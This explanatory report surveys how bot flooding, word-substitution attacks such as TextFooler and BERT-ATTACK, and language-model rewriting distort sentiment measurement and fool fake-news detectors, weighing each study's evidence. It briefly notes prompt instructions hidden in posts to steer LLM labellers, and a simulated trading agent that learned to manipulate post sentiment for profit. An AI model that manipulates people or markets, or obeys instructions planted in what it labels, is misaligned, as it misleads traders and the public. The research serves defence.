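The researchers called a tweet suspicious if it met at least one of the rules, and a bot tweet if it met at least two. They left verified accounts out of the bot group because many belong to news organisations that automate their posts. They identified 10,126 bot tweets, about 1.1% of the total.

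To measure tone, they added up positive and negative values for the words in each tweet. The average was −0.094 for bots and −0.049 for tweets that met none of the rules. Thieltges and colleagues concluded that bots had a detectable impact on the atmosphere of the discussion. The formula, which works for average scores as well as for shares, suggests otherwise:

$$b(s-h) = 0.011 \times (-0.094 + 0.049) \approx -0.0005$$

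The bots moved the average sentiment score from −0.049 to about −0.0495, a change too small to notice. They were nearly twice as negative as people, but there were too few of them to shift the average much. Even if all the suspicious tweets came from bots, the average would only be about −0.051. The researchers left open whether the bots also made people more negative.

The difference in tone is uncertain. The word list was in English, and the human tweets contained more Persian than the bot tweets. If the Persian tweets stayed in the average, they would have counted as roughly neutral and made people look calmer than they were. Some accounts in the bot group may also have been run by people. Of the 20 most active accounts in that group, ten posted from Twitter's own iPhone or Android app, and only one described itself as a bot.

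### How large can the error get?

Bots also posted a small share of the tweets in *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (Calisir and Brambilla, 2019), which collected 10 million tweets about the Brexit debate from January 2016 to October 2018. Of the accounts that still existed, 2.2% scored above 0.8 on Botometer. These accounts posted 25% more often than the others, so they produced about 2.7% of posts. If 40% of human posts and all bot posts were negative, the bots would raise the measured negative share by only 1.6 percentage points.

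That estimate is probably too low, because Botometer couldn't score accounts that Twitter had suspended or users had deleted. Calisir and Brambilla cite earlier work on a network of 13,493 bots that vanished shortly after the referendum. If the bot share were one-fifth, as Bessi and Ferrara reported for the 2016 US election, the error could be as large as in the invented example. How much flooding matters therefore depends largely on which accounts the analyst counts as bots.

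Bots may not be the largest source of error. Over the whole period, Calisir and Brambilla classified 432,000 users as supporting Remain and 309,000 as supporting Leave, so Remain had 58% of the users who took a side, compared with 48% of the vote in the referendum. Some people changed their minds after the referendum, but the sample also differed from the electorate, since only 45% of the tweets came from the UK.

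Sentiment is also a poor measure of support. Calisir and Brambilla give examples of tweets with the same tone and opposite positions on Brexit. One complains that the consequences of Brexit keep getting worse, and another says the European Union doesn't work. A classifier should label both negative. If bots flooded the debate with angry posts for one side, the share of negative posts would rise without showing which side had gained.

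### Wording posts to fool the classifier

The second route changes the labels the classifier gives to posts rather than the number of posts. The best-known method is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs the model's confidence in each label as well as the predicted label.

TextFooler first finds the words that matter most to the model. It deletes each word $w$ from the text $X$ in turn and measures how much the score for the correct label $Y$ falls:

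$$I(w) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \text{ without } w)$$

If deleting the word changes the label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. Starting with the most important word, it looks up as many as 50 words with similar vectors for each one. It keeps those that are the same part of speech and, according to an automatic score, leave the sentence close to its original meaning. If any of these replacements flip the label, the attack uses the one among them that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it uses the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

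The changes can look trivial. In one film review, the attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. On longer reviews from the film site IMDB, the attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a pre-trained language model that was then among the best classifiers, from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in an average review, and sent the model 1,134 queries per review.

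Much of the attack's effect came from choosing which words to replace. On a set of short film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen words cut it only to 68.3%. Jin and colleagues also had people label 100 of the short reviews altered to fool an older network. The labels for the altered and original versions agreed 92% of the time, so a few of the apparent successes had probably changed the sentiment for readers too.

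DeepWordBug, an earlier attack, finds the important words in a similar way and then misspells them. Alsmadi and colleagues describe it swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting single letters. *Breaking BERT* (2025) reports that DeepWordBug cut accuracy on IMDB reviews from 87% to 26%. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90%, with fewer changed words and fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler. *Breaking BERT* uses the model's internals to attack a tweet classifier, and its examples show how easily a replacement can change the sentiment it should preserve. Changing "dying for" to "craving" keeps a tweet positive, but changing "expensive" to "cheap" alters what the writer feels about the product.

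These attacks change $s$ in the formula, the share of bot posts that the classifier labels negative, without changing how readers understand the posts. Suppose the operators in the earlier example reworded their 2,250 negative posts and fooled the classifier with 80% of them. It would count only 450 as negative, and the measured share for all posts would be 35.6%. A company watching this figure would think people were happier than they are, even though half the posts about it were hostile. Someone spreading a false story can also change its tone to get past a fake-news detector that relies on sentiment. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) tests this kind of attack.

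The main obstacle for a real attacker is access, because someone posting on social media doesn't normally see the output of an analyst's classifier, let alone get a thousand tries at each text. They could practise on a different model, but Jin and colleagues found that this helped only a little. Two older networks correctly classified 89–90% of the original IMDB reviews and 84–85% of the altered versions that had fooled BERT. An attacker has a much better chance if the analyst uses a model that anyone can download and test.

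### One changed word and a stock prediction

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, combined the two routes by adding new posts that contained a misleading word. They attacked three models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks and 57,533 tweets from 2014 to 2016.

An attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so the researchers copied a genuine tweet about the company, changed one word and added the copy to the model's input as a quote tweet. In one example, the tweet said that the mining company BHP expected details of a deal to be "filled in" on Tuesday. Changing "filled" to "exercised" switched the prediction from up to down, although it only made the wording clumsy.

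The attack used the models' internals to choose the tweet, the word and the replacement. Its success rates were modest:

| Model | Random change | Best of two search methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 19.7% |

Allowing the attack to change more words or add more tweets barely helped. Replacing the original tweet worked much better than adding a copy, but an ordinary user can't do that.

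The researchers then simulated an investor who started with $10,000 and bought whatever Stocknet predicted would rise. After about two years, the investor had about $4,300 with the attack and $7,500 without it. Xie and colleagues describe the $3,200 difference as the cost of the attack, but the investor lost a quarter of the money even without the attack, so a real trader probably wouldn't have relied on the strategy for two years.

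The tests also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The researchers attacked only predictions that turned out to be correct, which nobody can identify before the price moves. A real attacker would also flip some wrong predictions to right ones and make the investor money. The study shows that one odd word in one extra tweet can change a model's forecast, but it doesn't show that an outsider could reliably cause losses.

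### Are language models sturdier?

Many analysts now ask a large language model to label sentiment instead of training a classifier. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared five such models with three older ones on sentences from film reviews. GPT-4o made 17 kinds of small change to the sentences, such as misspelling a word, replacing it with a synonym, adding "not" or rewriting the sentence in casual English, with up to about 100 altered sentences for each kind. People checked the changes and decided whether the correct label had changed. The score is the percentage of sentences for which a model went from right to wrong or wrong to right, so lower is better.

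| Model | Average over all changes | Negation | Added sentiment word | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.5 | 22.9 | 19.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 | 7.6 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| T5 | 5.3 | 25.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.0 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.8 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 16.7 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

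Four of the five large models were somewhat more stable than the older ones. The fifth, Claude 3.5, did worse than all three older models, so size alone doesn't guarantee stability. Every model had trouble with negation. Each change was tested on about 100 sentences, so many of the differences between models are within the margin of error. GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison, is no longer current.

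*FLUKE* also used ordinary edits and did not search for the ones most likely to fool each model. In TextFooler's tests, random replacements did little damage to BERT, but targeted ones made it almost useless. The scores in *FLUKE* therefore suggest that language models cope better with the everyday variety of posts, but provide little evidence of how they would do against a determined attacker.

Language models also have a weakness that the older classifiers lack, because they follow instructions written in ordinary language and a post can contain an instruction about how to label it. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tests a defence that renames the labels "positive" and "negative" so that an instruction in a post is less likely to match them. Performance with the renamed labels varied widely between models.

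A model can also be misled by false text that it reads correctly, such as a fabricated report of a company's collapse that it interprets as bad news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested trading agents, which are language models that read the news and decide what to buy and sell. In a simulator, fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time on average over 10,000 decisions on 15 stocks. The fabricated stories used the same signs of credibility as real news, so a filter that looks only at the text can't separate the two.

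### Who relies on these figures?

Traders are the most directly exposed to bots, because software can act on a sentiment score before anyone has read the post. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes high-frequency trading systems and quantitative funds that use sentiment models to trigger orders immediately. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026), written from a hedge fund's perspective, finds that most pipelines built on language models don't control for the quality of their sources.

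*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes Adversarial News, an experiment that altered headlines on a single day. It used hidden text and look-alike letters from other alphabets, which a reader would not notice. FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, gave wrong answers 67% of the time with one kind of change and 99% with the other. Annual returns fell by an average of 3.67 percentage points, and by 17.7 in the worst case. This is stronger evidence of a risk to traders than the 2022 study provides, although both were experiments.

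*Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) merges related news coverage before scoring it, so a story doesn't gain weight just because many outlets repeat it. Applied to social media, the same step would reduce the effect of many bots posting the same claim, though it would help less if they posted different claims.

Mahmood and colleagues list uses of sentiment analysis for campaigns and companies, such as predicting elections, finding influential users and learning which features of a phone customers like. Someone usually looks at these results before anyone acts on them, which gives some protection if that person also reads a sample of the posts. A journalist can make the same check before reporting that "Twitter is furious". For researchers, the problem can last longer because a distorted dataset can stay in use for years. Yang and colleagues warn that bots may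 distort researchers' analyses if researchers don't deal with the bots first.

### Do operators aim at the measurement?

Most bot campaigns would affect sentiment figures even if their operators weren't trying to. Angry posts both influence readers and raise the share of posts classified as negative, so analysts can't tell from the posts alone which effect the operator wanted.

It can be hard to tell whether a false post was meant to fool people or software. In 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House, and the US stock market lost $136 billion in value within a minute. Xie and colleagues cite this as a warning to anyone who trades based on social media posts, but they don't count it as an adversarial attack. The tweet was a plain lie that both people and software would have understood, so the market's reaction doesn't show which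 the hacker was targeting.

Some bots promote shares and cryptocurrencies, posting in large volumes to manipulate prices. Yang and colleagues cite several studies of such bots, and Botometer's training set on stocks includes 7,102 bots identified by signs of coordination. These campaigns could work by persuading small investors to buy, by triggering trading software, or both.

Software can learn to target sentiment measurement, at least in a simulation. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes an artificial market in which a trading agent could also publish posts that other traders saw. The agent learned by trial and error to maximise its reward, and it increased its profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. The other traders were also simulated, so the result shows that the strategy can be profitable, but not that anyone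 uses it.

Text changes that serve a purpose only against software, such as look-alike letters and hidden text, would be clearer evidence of intent. They do nothing to persuade a reader, so finding them in a campaign's posts would suggest that the operators meant to fool software. Even then, the target might be the platform's moderation filter rather than sentiment analysis.

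## How can a few changed words fool a fake-news detector?

The kind of search that TextFooler runs on film reviews also works on fake-news detectors. An attacker finds the words that most affect the label and replaces them until the label changes. In some tests, researchers who could see the detector's scores and try hundreds or thousands of versions changed the label on almost every text. When attackers had only ten tries and couldn't see the scores, similar attacks nearly always failed against three of four detectors that look up evidence. Many of the reported successes changed what the text claimed, so they wouldn't have helped spread the original story.

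### Searching for the right word

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, describe an attack on a propaganda detector. A sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and went on to say that the Trump administration was firm with Russia. The detector labelled it propaganda with 94.8% confidence. An attack called BERT-ATTACK tried 26 versions and found that changing only "Despite" to "Given" made the detector label the sentence as free of propaganda, with 54.7% confidence.

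BERT-ATTACK ranks the words and replaces them one at a time, much as TextFooler does. The main difference is that its replacements come from BERT, which can fill gaps in text with words that fit the sentence.

Other attacks use beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at once and extends each of them, or a genetic algorithm, which combines the best parts of many altered texts. These searches can find successful changes that a word-by-word search misses, but they usually need more queries.

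All of these searches depend on seeing the detector's score. A replacement that lowers the detector's confidence from 95% to 80% leaves the label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" can't tell that it helped.

In a fair test, the altered text still makes the original claim and reads naturally. The detector should also have labelled the original correctly, because otherwise the new label may simply correct a mistake. The attacker should need no more queries than a real user could send. Few tests meet all these conditions. Even the "Given" example is debatable, because the new word turns a concession into a reason.

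### The BODEGA benchmark

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built a benchmark called BODEGA to compare attacks on four tasks, with about 400 test texts for each. They ran eight attacks, and the table shows the highest-scoring one for each task.

| Text | What counts as non-credible | Best attack | Labels flipped | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | It comes from a hyperpartisan source | BERT-ATTACK | 90% | 0.56 | 910 |
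| Single sentence | It uses a propaganda technique | Genetic | 84% | 0.49 | 887 |
| Claim with Wikipedia evidence | The evidence refutes the claim | BERT-ATTACK | 83% | 0.57 | 153 |
| Twitter thread | It starts from a rumour | BERT-ATTACK | 62% | 0.25 | 860 |

Only the fact-checking task, in the third row, is about whether a statement is true. An article counts as non-credible because of who published it, and some rumours turn out to be true.

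The figures are averages over four detectors. The researchers trained a BiLSTM, a small network, from scratch, and further trained BERT and two versions of Google's Gemma language model, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, on labelled examples. The attacker can see the detector's score, knows its general design, has its training data and can send unlimited queries.

The BODEGA score of an altered text is the product of three numbers:

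$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

Confusion is 1 if the label flips and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is one minus the share of characters that differ. The number that differ is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. For example, an attack that flips the label, scores 0.80 for semantic similarity and changes 5% of the characters has a BODEGA score of 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

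The average over all texts includes a zero for every failure, so it reflects both how often an attack works and how little it changes the text. BERT-ATTACK scored 0.25 on rumours by flipping 62% of the labels, though its altered texts had rather poor similarity to the originals. DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, got the same score on news articles by flipping only 33% of the labels but leaving the texts almost intact.

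The flip rates in the table are also a looser measure than the usual success rate because they count every changed label, even when the detector had misclassified the original text. The researchers ran a second, stricter set of tests using only non-credible texts that the detector had correctly flagged.

### An attack that learns from earlier attempts

BERT-ATTACK starts afresh with each text. A professional operation would probably remember what had worked before. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) introduces XARELLO, an attack designed to imitate this. It uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In a practice phase, it makes up to five replacements in a text and receives a reward whenever the detector's score moves toward the other label, with a full reward if the label flips. After 20 passes through the practice texts, it stops learning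 and attacks new ones.

On the fact-checking task, XARELLO flipped 99.5% of BERT's labels with an average of 7.4 queries per text, while BERT-ATTACK flipped 77% with an average of 147. On news articles, XARELLO flipped only 58% of BERT's labels, compared with 97% for BERT-ATTACK, because a long article has too many possible changes for XARELLO to explore in practice.

The count of seven similar posts, which a platform might well allow, leaves out XARELLO's practice phase. The program practised on 3,200 fact-checking texts and made at least five trial replacements in each text on every pass. That comes to at least 320,000 replacements over all the passes, and it needed the detector's score for each one. The results also weren't always readable, because the program often replaced parts of words. In one case, it turned "vocations" into "vassations".

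### Why a larger model can be easier to fool

The BODEGA paper reports that attacks on Gemma, the larger model, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. This figure comes from the stricter tests on the fact-checking task, where the best attack scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against Gemma. The 27% is the relative rise in the BODEGA score, so it doesn't mean that 27% more false claims got through.

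The gap was smaller for propaganda (6%) and rumours (13%). It was reversed for hyperpartisan articles, with scores of 0.57 against BERT and 0.31 against the larger Gemma. The BiLSTM, by far the smallest of the four, was the easiest to fool on every task. Larger detectors were therefore not consistently easier or harder to fool, even though the Gemma models were generally more accurate on unaltered texts.

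Przybyła and colleagues do not determine the cause. One plausible explanation is that ordinary training rewards a detector for labelling each example correctly, but not for giving two versions of the same sentence the same label. A larger model can respond to finer differences in wording. This helps with ordinary texts, but some of those differences will correlate with the labels only by chance, and an attacker can exploit them.

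XARELLO, which also found Gemma easier to fool than BERT, suggests that the datasets may have been too small for tuning such a large network. BODEGA's results don't fit this explanation well, because the fact-checking task had the most training examples (172,763) and also the widest gap between the two models. The training method could be part of the reason, because BODEGA saved memory by adjusting only a small part of Gemma but trained BERT in the standard way.

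### Did the claims survive?

Automatic similarity scores can miss a change that a reader would notice at once. This mattered in a 2024 contest at CheckThat!, a series of public competitions on fact-checking technology. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams attacked detectors on BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth about COVID-19. One detector was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and the organisers had trained it on examples from BERT-ATTACK to make it harder to fool.

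People then compared 100 successful examples from each team with the originals. All of the examples came from attacks on the hardened RoBERTa detector in the fact-checking task. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often an attack both fooled the detector and kept the meaning.

| Team | Main changes | BODEGA score | Labels flipped | Meaning kept | Both |
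|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Replaced and deleted words | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | Replaced words | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike letters, split words | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike letters, replaced words | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike letters | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

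The two teams with the best automatic scores had the worst results when people checked the meaning. A language model that fills gaps suggests words that fit the sentence, so it can replace 1990 with 1991 in a sentence about when something happened. This changes the claim but barely affects the similarity scores.

Some of these "successes" may be correct answers by the detector. In one BODEGA example, the evidence and the claim both said that *Hannah and Her Sisters* was a 1986 film. The attack changed the year in the claim to 1987, and the detector changed its label. If the first label was correct, the second was too, because the edited claim contradicted the evidence.

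Changing words without changing the meaning is hardest in fact-checking, because one word can decide whether a claim is true. In longer texts, a changed word often has little effect on the meaning. The BODEGA team examined the 20 best-scoring examples from each task in one set of attacks, and judged that the meaning had survived in 19 of the news articles but only 15 of the fact-checking texts. Swapping in look-alike letters preserves the meaning in any text, though readers may distrust a post whose letters look odd.

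The TextTrojaners team published a fuller study of its method the following year, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). The team reports a success rate of over 99% in the summary, but 97% in its analysis of all the tasks together. More than a third of the successful attacks replaced only one word. The team also acknowledges that in the contest's human check, 63% of its examples had changed the meaning and 30% made no sense.

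### When the facts change and the label doesn't

Detectors that rely on wording can also make the opposite mistake and miss a change that turns a true story false. *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2019) tested this on Fakebox, a detector that judged whether an article was written like real news. The researchers altered the facts by hand in true articles that Fakebox had accepted.

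Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout one article lowered the detector's score by only 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping the doer and the target of an action did not change the score. A detector that just adds up word weights would also score both versions the same, because "the police shot the gangster" and "the gangster shot the police" contain the same words. Mixing two unrelated articles, which scored 0.72 and 0.77, produced one that scored 0.86.

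Zhou and colleagues give only a few examples of altered articles and no overall failure rate. They tested Fakebox more systematically on 6,335 unaltered articles. Excluding cases where it was unsure, Fakebox wrongly flagged 56% of the real articles. Many of the wrongly flagged articles were about subjects such as terrorism or Trump, or weren't in a journalistic style.

In *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, Flores and Hao (2022) trained one BERT detector on news from the 2016 US election and another on LIAR, a collection of short political statements. The election-news detector was 98.8% accurate on ordinary test examples. Using a script to negate sentences by adding or removing "not" changed only 0.3% of the detector's labels. Replacing a politician's name with that of someone from the other party changed 4%.

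The name test is more convincing because Flores and Hao checked by hand that each swap made a true statement false, so an ideal detector would have changed every label. The negation script sometimes didn't negate what it was supposed to, and negating one sentence doesn't necessarily make a whole article false.

The LIAR detector changed 15.5% of its labels after negation and 20% after a name swap. These changes may not reflect a better grasp of the facts, because the detector was only 57.5% accurate with two possible labels, and a model that close to chance can change its label for almost any reason.

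Detectors are too sensitive to wording yet barely react to a reversed meaning because the researchers behind these two findings chose different kinds of words to change. BERT-ATTACK searches for the few words that affect the label, whether or not they matter to the claim. Flores and Hao changed words that matter to the claim, and most of these changes had little effect on the label. In both cases the detector was responding to the wording instead of checking the facts. In 2026, *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* found that current text-based detectors still made errors when a language model changed an article's tone.

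### What if the platform limits queries and hides scores?

The strongest attacks rely on access that social media platforms don't give. The BODEGA paper acknowledges that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. A later study, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), estimated that platforms let a user post 10 to 100 times a day, and it limited attackers to 50 queries per text. It also tested its own attack, TREPAT, which uses a language model to rephrase short passages and then tries out the individual changes.

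The table gives the share of BERT's labels that each attack flipped. The figures without a limit come from the XARELLO study, which used the same test texts.

| Text | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 97% | 0% | 19% |
| Single sentences | 70% | 35% | 39% |
| Claims with evidence | 77% | 31% | 44% |
| Twitter threads | 44% | 5% | 14% |

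BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article, which averaged 709 words, because it used up its queries before it had finished testing which words mattered. TREPAT did better, but it still needed the detector's scores. The researchers kept this requirement partly so that nobody could use the tool directly against a platform.

In *CAMOUFLAGE*, Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) also removed the scores. They allowed ten queries per claim and revealed only whether the detector labelled the claim true or false. Their targets were four systems that look up evidence, including the commercial service Perplexity. TextFooler, DeepWordBug and two similar attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time against three of the systems, and 11–27% of the time against the fourth, an older one called ClaimBuster. Some of the failures were due to strict checks on meaning. Rewriting the whole claim succeeded much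 more often.

An attacker can get around these limits by testing altered texts on another model, where queries are unrestricted and the scores are visible, and then posting the ones that fool it. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that texts altered to fool one model also fool another. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) describes an attack that trained a substitute model on a fake-news detector's scores for 1,000 words, so it still needed some access to the detector's scores. The altered texts could fool the original detector, though it was easier to make real news look fake than to make fake news look real.

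How well an attack made for one model works on another depends on the two models. In *SemAttack* (2022), texts altered to fool an older type of network also fooled BERT up to 81% of the time, but texts altered to fool BERT fooled the older network only about 30% of the time. These models sorted news by topic, not by whether it was true. Fooling several practice models first may help an attack work on a new one, but the evidence for this in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) is thin. Its example is a single sentence that a new model mislabelled with 50.2% confidence.

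The low success rates that Bethany and colleagues found also reflect how well attacks transfer between models, because the word-replacement attacks were developed against a stand-in. The stand-in was a RoBERTa model that used only the wording of a claim, while the real targets compared claims with evidence. A stand-in more like the targets might have worked better. The BODEGA paper points out that many developers build on the same few language models, so their detectors may share weaknesses. The XARELLO paper, by two of the same researchers, says that altered texts work only on the model for which the attacker made them. Transfer test results fall between these two positions.

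Even a low success rate could be useful to someone running many accounts. If 4% of altered posts got past a filter, 1,000 attempts would put 40 posts online. The operator wouldn't need to know in advance which posts would get through, but would need enough accounts to keep posting after the platform responded to the other 960.

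## What happens when a language model rewrites a false story?

A language model can reword a whole story for a few cents, and the person using it doesn't have to query the detector first. How well the rewritten story evades detection depends on the instruction. In tests, plain paraphrase of false stories usually lowered detectors' scores by less than ten points, though some fell by more than 12. Rewriting a fake in the style of a respected newspaper, or in a calmer tone, can lower scores further because many detectors treat style and tone as signs of truth. Rewriting can also make a fake easier to detect, since some detectors have learned to treat machine-written text as fake.

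The word-replacement attacks often changed the claim they were supposed to preserve. A model that rewrites freely has more ways to keep the claim intact, but also more chances to alter a fact. Most of the studies below assume that rewriting leaves false stories false and true stories true, and few check this thoroughly.

### Plain paraphrase

In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had three language models (GPT, Llama and Pegasus) paraphrase two collections of real and fake items. They then ran 17 detectors on the originals and the paraphrases. The detectors ranged from simple classifiers that count words to pre-trained language models such as BERT. The table gives F1 scores for three of the detectors.

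| Data and detector | Original | GPT | Llama | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 news, BERT | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.877 |
| COVID-19 news, CNN | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| LIAR, BERT | 0.232 | 0.251 | 0.243 | 0.238 |
| LIAR, LSTM | 0.258 | 0.229 | 0.247 | 0.192 |

On the COVID-19 items, all 17 detectors did best on the original text, but their scores were only slightly lower on the paraphrases. The largest drop, just under 0.07, was for the CNN, a network of sliding filters like the one built for LIAR. On LIAR there was no clear pattern. BERT did slightly better on every paraphrase than on the originals, while the LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, did worse. LIAR has six possible labels, and the detectors scored only about 0.25 on the original text, so their scores had little room to fall.

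Das and Dodge's figures don't fully support their conclusion that paraphrasing can be an effective way to evade detectors. They paraphrased the real items as well as the fake ones, and F1 combines the errors on both, so the drop in F1 doesn't show how many more fakes went undetected. Pegasus, which reduced detector performance the most on the COVID-19 items, was also the least faithful paraphraser of those items, with an average similarity score 1.78 standard deviations below GPT's. Some of the detectors' errors may therefore have come from changes in meaning.

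### The tone can change while the similarity score stays high

The similarity score in that study was BERTScore. It represents each word as a vector that depends on the surrounding words, matches each word with the closest one in the other text, and averages the matches. Das and Dodge noticed that many paraphrases with high BERTScores had a different tone from the original. They measured the change with a sentiment classifier:

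$$S = (P_h - N_h) - (P_l - N_l)$$

$P$ and $N$ are a text's positive and negative scores, and $h$ and $l$ mark the human original and the language model's paraphrase. If $S$ is above zero, the paraphrase is more negative than the original. When GPT paraphrased the COVID-19 items, the score shifted by more than 0.5 in either direction for 6.86% of texts, and by more than 1 for 0.45%.

In one case, BERT correctly flagged a false item containing the words "hoax" and "misinformation". Llama's paraphrase included the phrase "essential tip" and mentioned verifying accuracy, and BERT labelled it true. The original scored 0.58 for negative sentiment and 0.01 for positive, while the paraphrase scored 0.08 and 0.21, so $S$ is about −0.70.

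A paraphrase can change a text's tone and still get a high BERTScore, which Das and Dodge think shouldn't be possible. Words with opposite tones often appear in similar sentences, so the vectors that BERTScore compares are similar. A text can also keep its facts while its tone changes, as when "setback" replaces "disaster". A researcher who relies on BERTScore to confirm that a paraphrase is neutral may therefore be testing a change of tone without knowing it.

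It is still unclear whether tone caused the detectors' errors. Das and Dodge describe the shift in tone as a possible reason. They examined two misclassified examples closely but didn't check whether detectors made more mistakes on the paraphrases whose tone had shifted. The studies that change style or tone on purpose test this better.

### Imitating a publisher

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN or the New York Times, and real articles in the style of two tabloids, the National Enquirer and The Sun. Pairing each respected publisher with each tabloid gave four altered test sets. The researchers ran 13 detectors on articles from PolitiFact, GossipCop and Labeled Unreliable News (LUN), a collection whose fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

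The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for CNN and the National Enquirer combined. RoBERTa was trained on each collection, while the two larger models had no training for the task.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

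Every detector lost accuracy, and LLaMA2 lost the most, 38.3 points on LUN. The test sets contained equal numbers of real and fake articles, so a program that gave every article the same label would score about 33. After restyling, LLaMA2 did no better than that on LUN. The trained detectors also lost far more on LUN than on GossipCop. Wu and colleagues think this is because satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a recognisable style, so a detector trained on them relies more on style.

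One LUN article falsely claimed that cannabis oil could treat cancer. RoBERTa classified the original as fake but two restyled versions as real, although both repeated the false claim.

The overall drops exaggerate what a publisher of fake news would gain, because such a publisher can restyle its own stories but can't change how CNN writes. Wu and colleagues altered both real and fake articles and reported combined scores, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from fake stories classified as real and how much from real stories classified as fake. The second error would matter to someone who wanted to discredit genuine news, for example by posting lurid versions of true stories.

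### Confident mistakes

A wrong label does less harm if the detector has low confidence in it, because a platform can send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so labels given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested the calibration of three small language models on the restyled articles. The models had no training for the task.

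On the original LUN articles, LLaMA-3-8B was 86.9% accurate, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. On the restyled versions, its accuracy fell to about 49% on average and to 37.1% on the worst of the four sets. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 32 points. A reviewer who saw only the low-confidence cases would have missed most of these errors.

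Singh and colleagues also read off the model's provisional answer after each layer of its calculation. With original articles, the model became overconfident as its answer settled, but the last layers corrected this. With restyled articles, its confidence stayed high even though it was less accurate.

For every combination of model and dataset, accuracy on the most damaging set was worse than chance. If restyling had only removed useful information, accuracy would have fallen towards 50%. The lower accuracy suggests that the models were using style to predict the label, and the attack had reversed the styles. But Singh and colleagues don't report errors on real and fake articles separately, so the models may have failed mainly on one kind.

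Newer models may be less sensitive to style, although the evidence is thin. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested three of them on 50 real entertainment stories and on versions rewritten to read more like hard news. If a sober style made stories more believable, the models should have flagged fewer of the rewrites. GPT-5.2 flagged 11 originals and 16 rewrites, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged one original and two rewrites, and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged five of each. These differences are small enough to be chance. The test included no fake stories, so it doesn't show whether a sober style would help one get past these models.

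### Training a detector to ignore style

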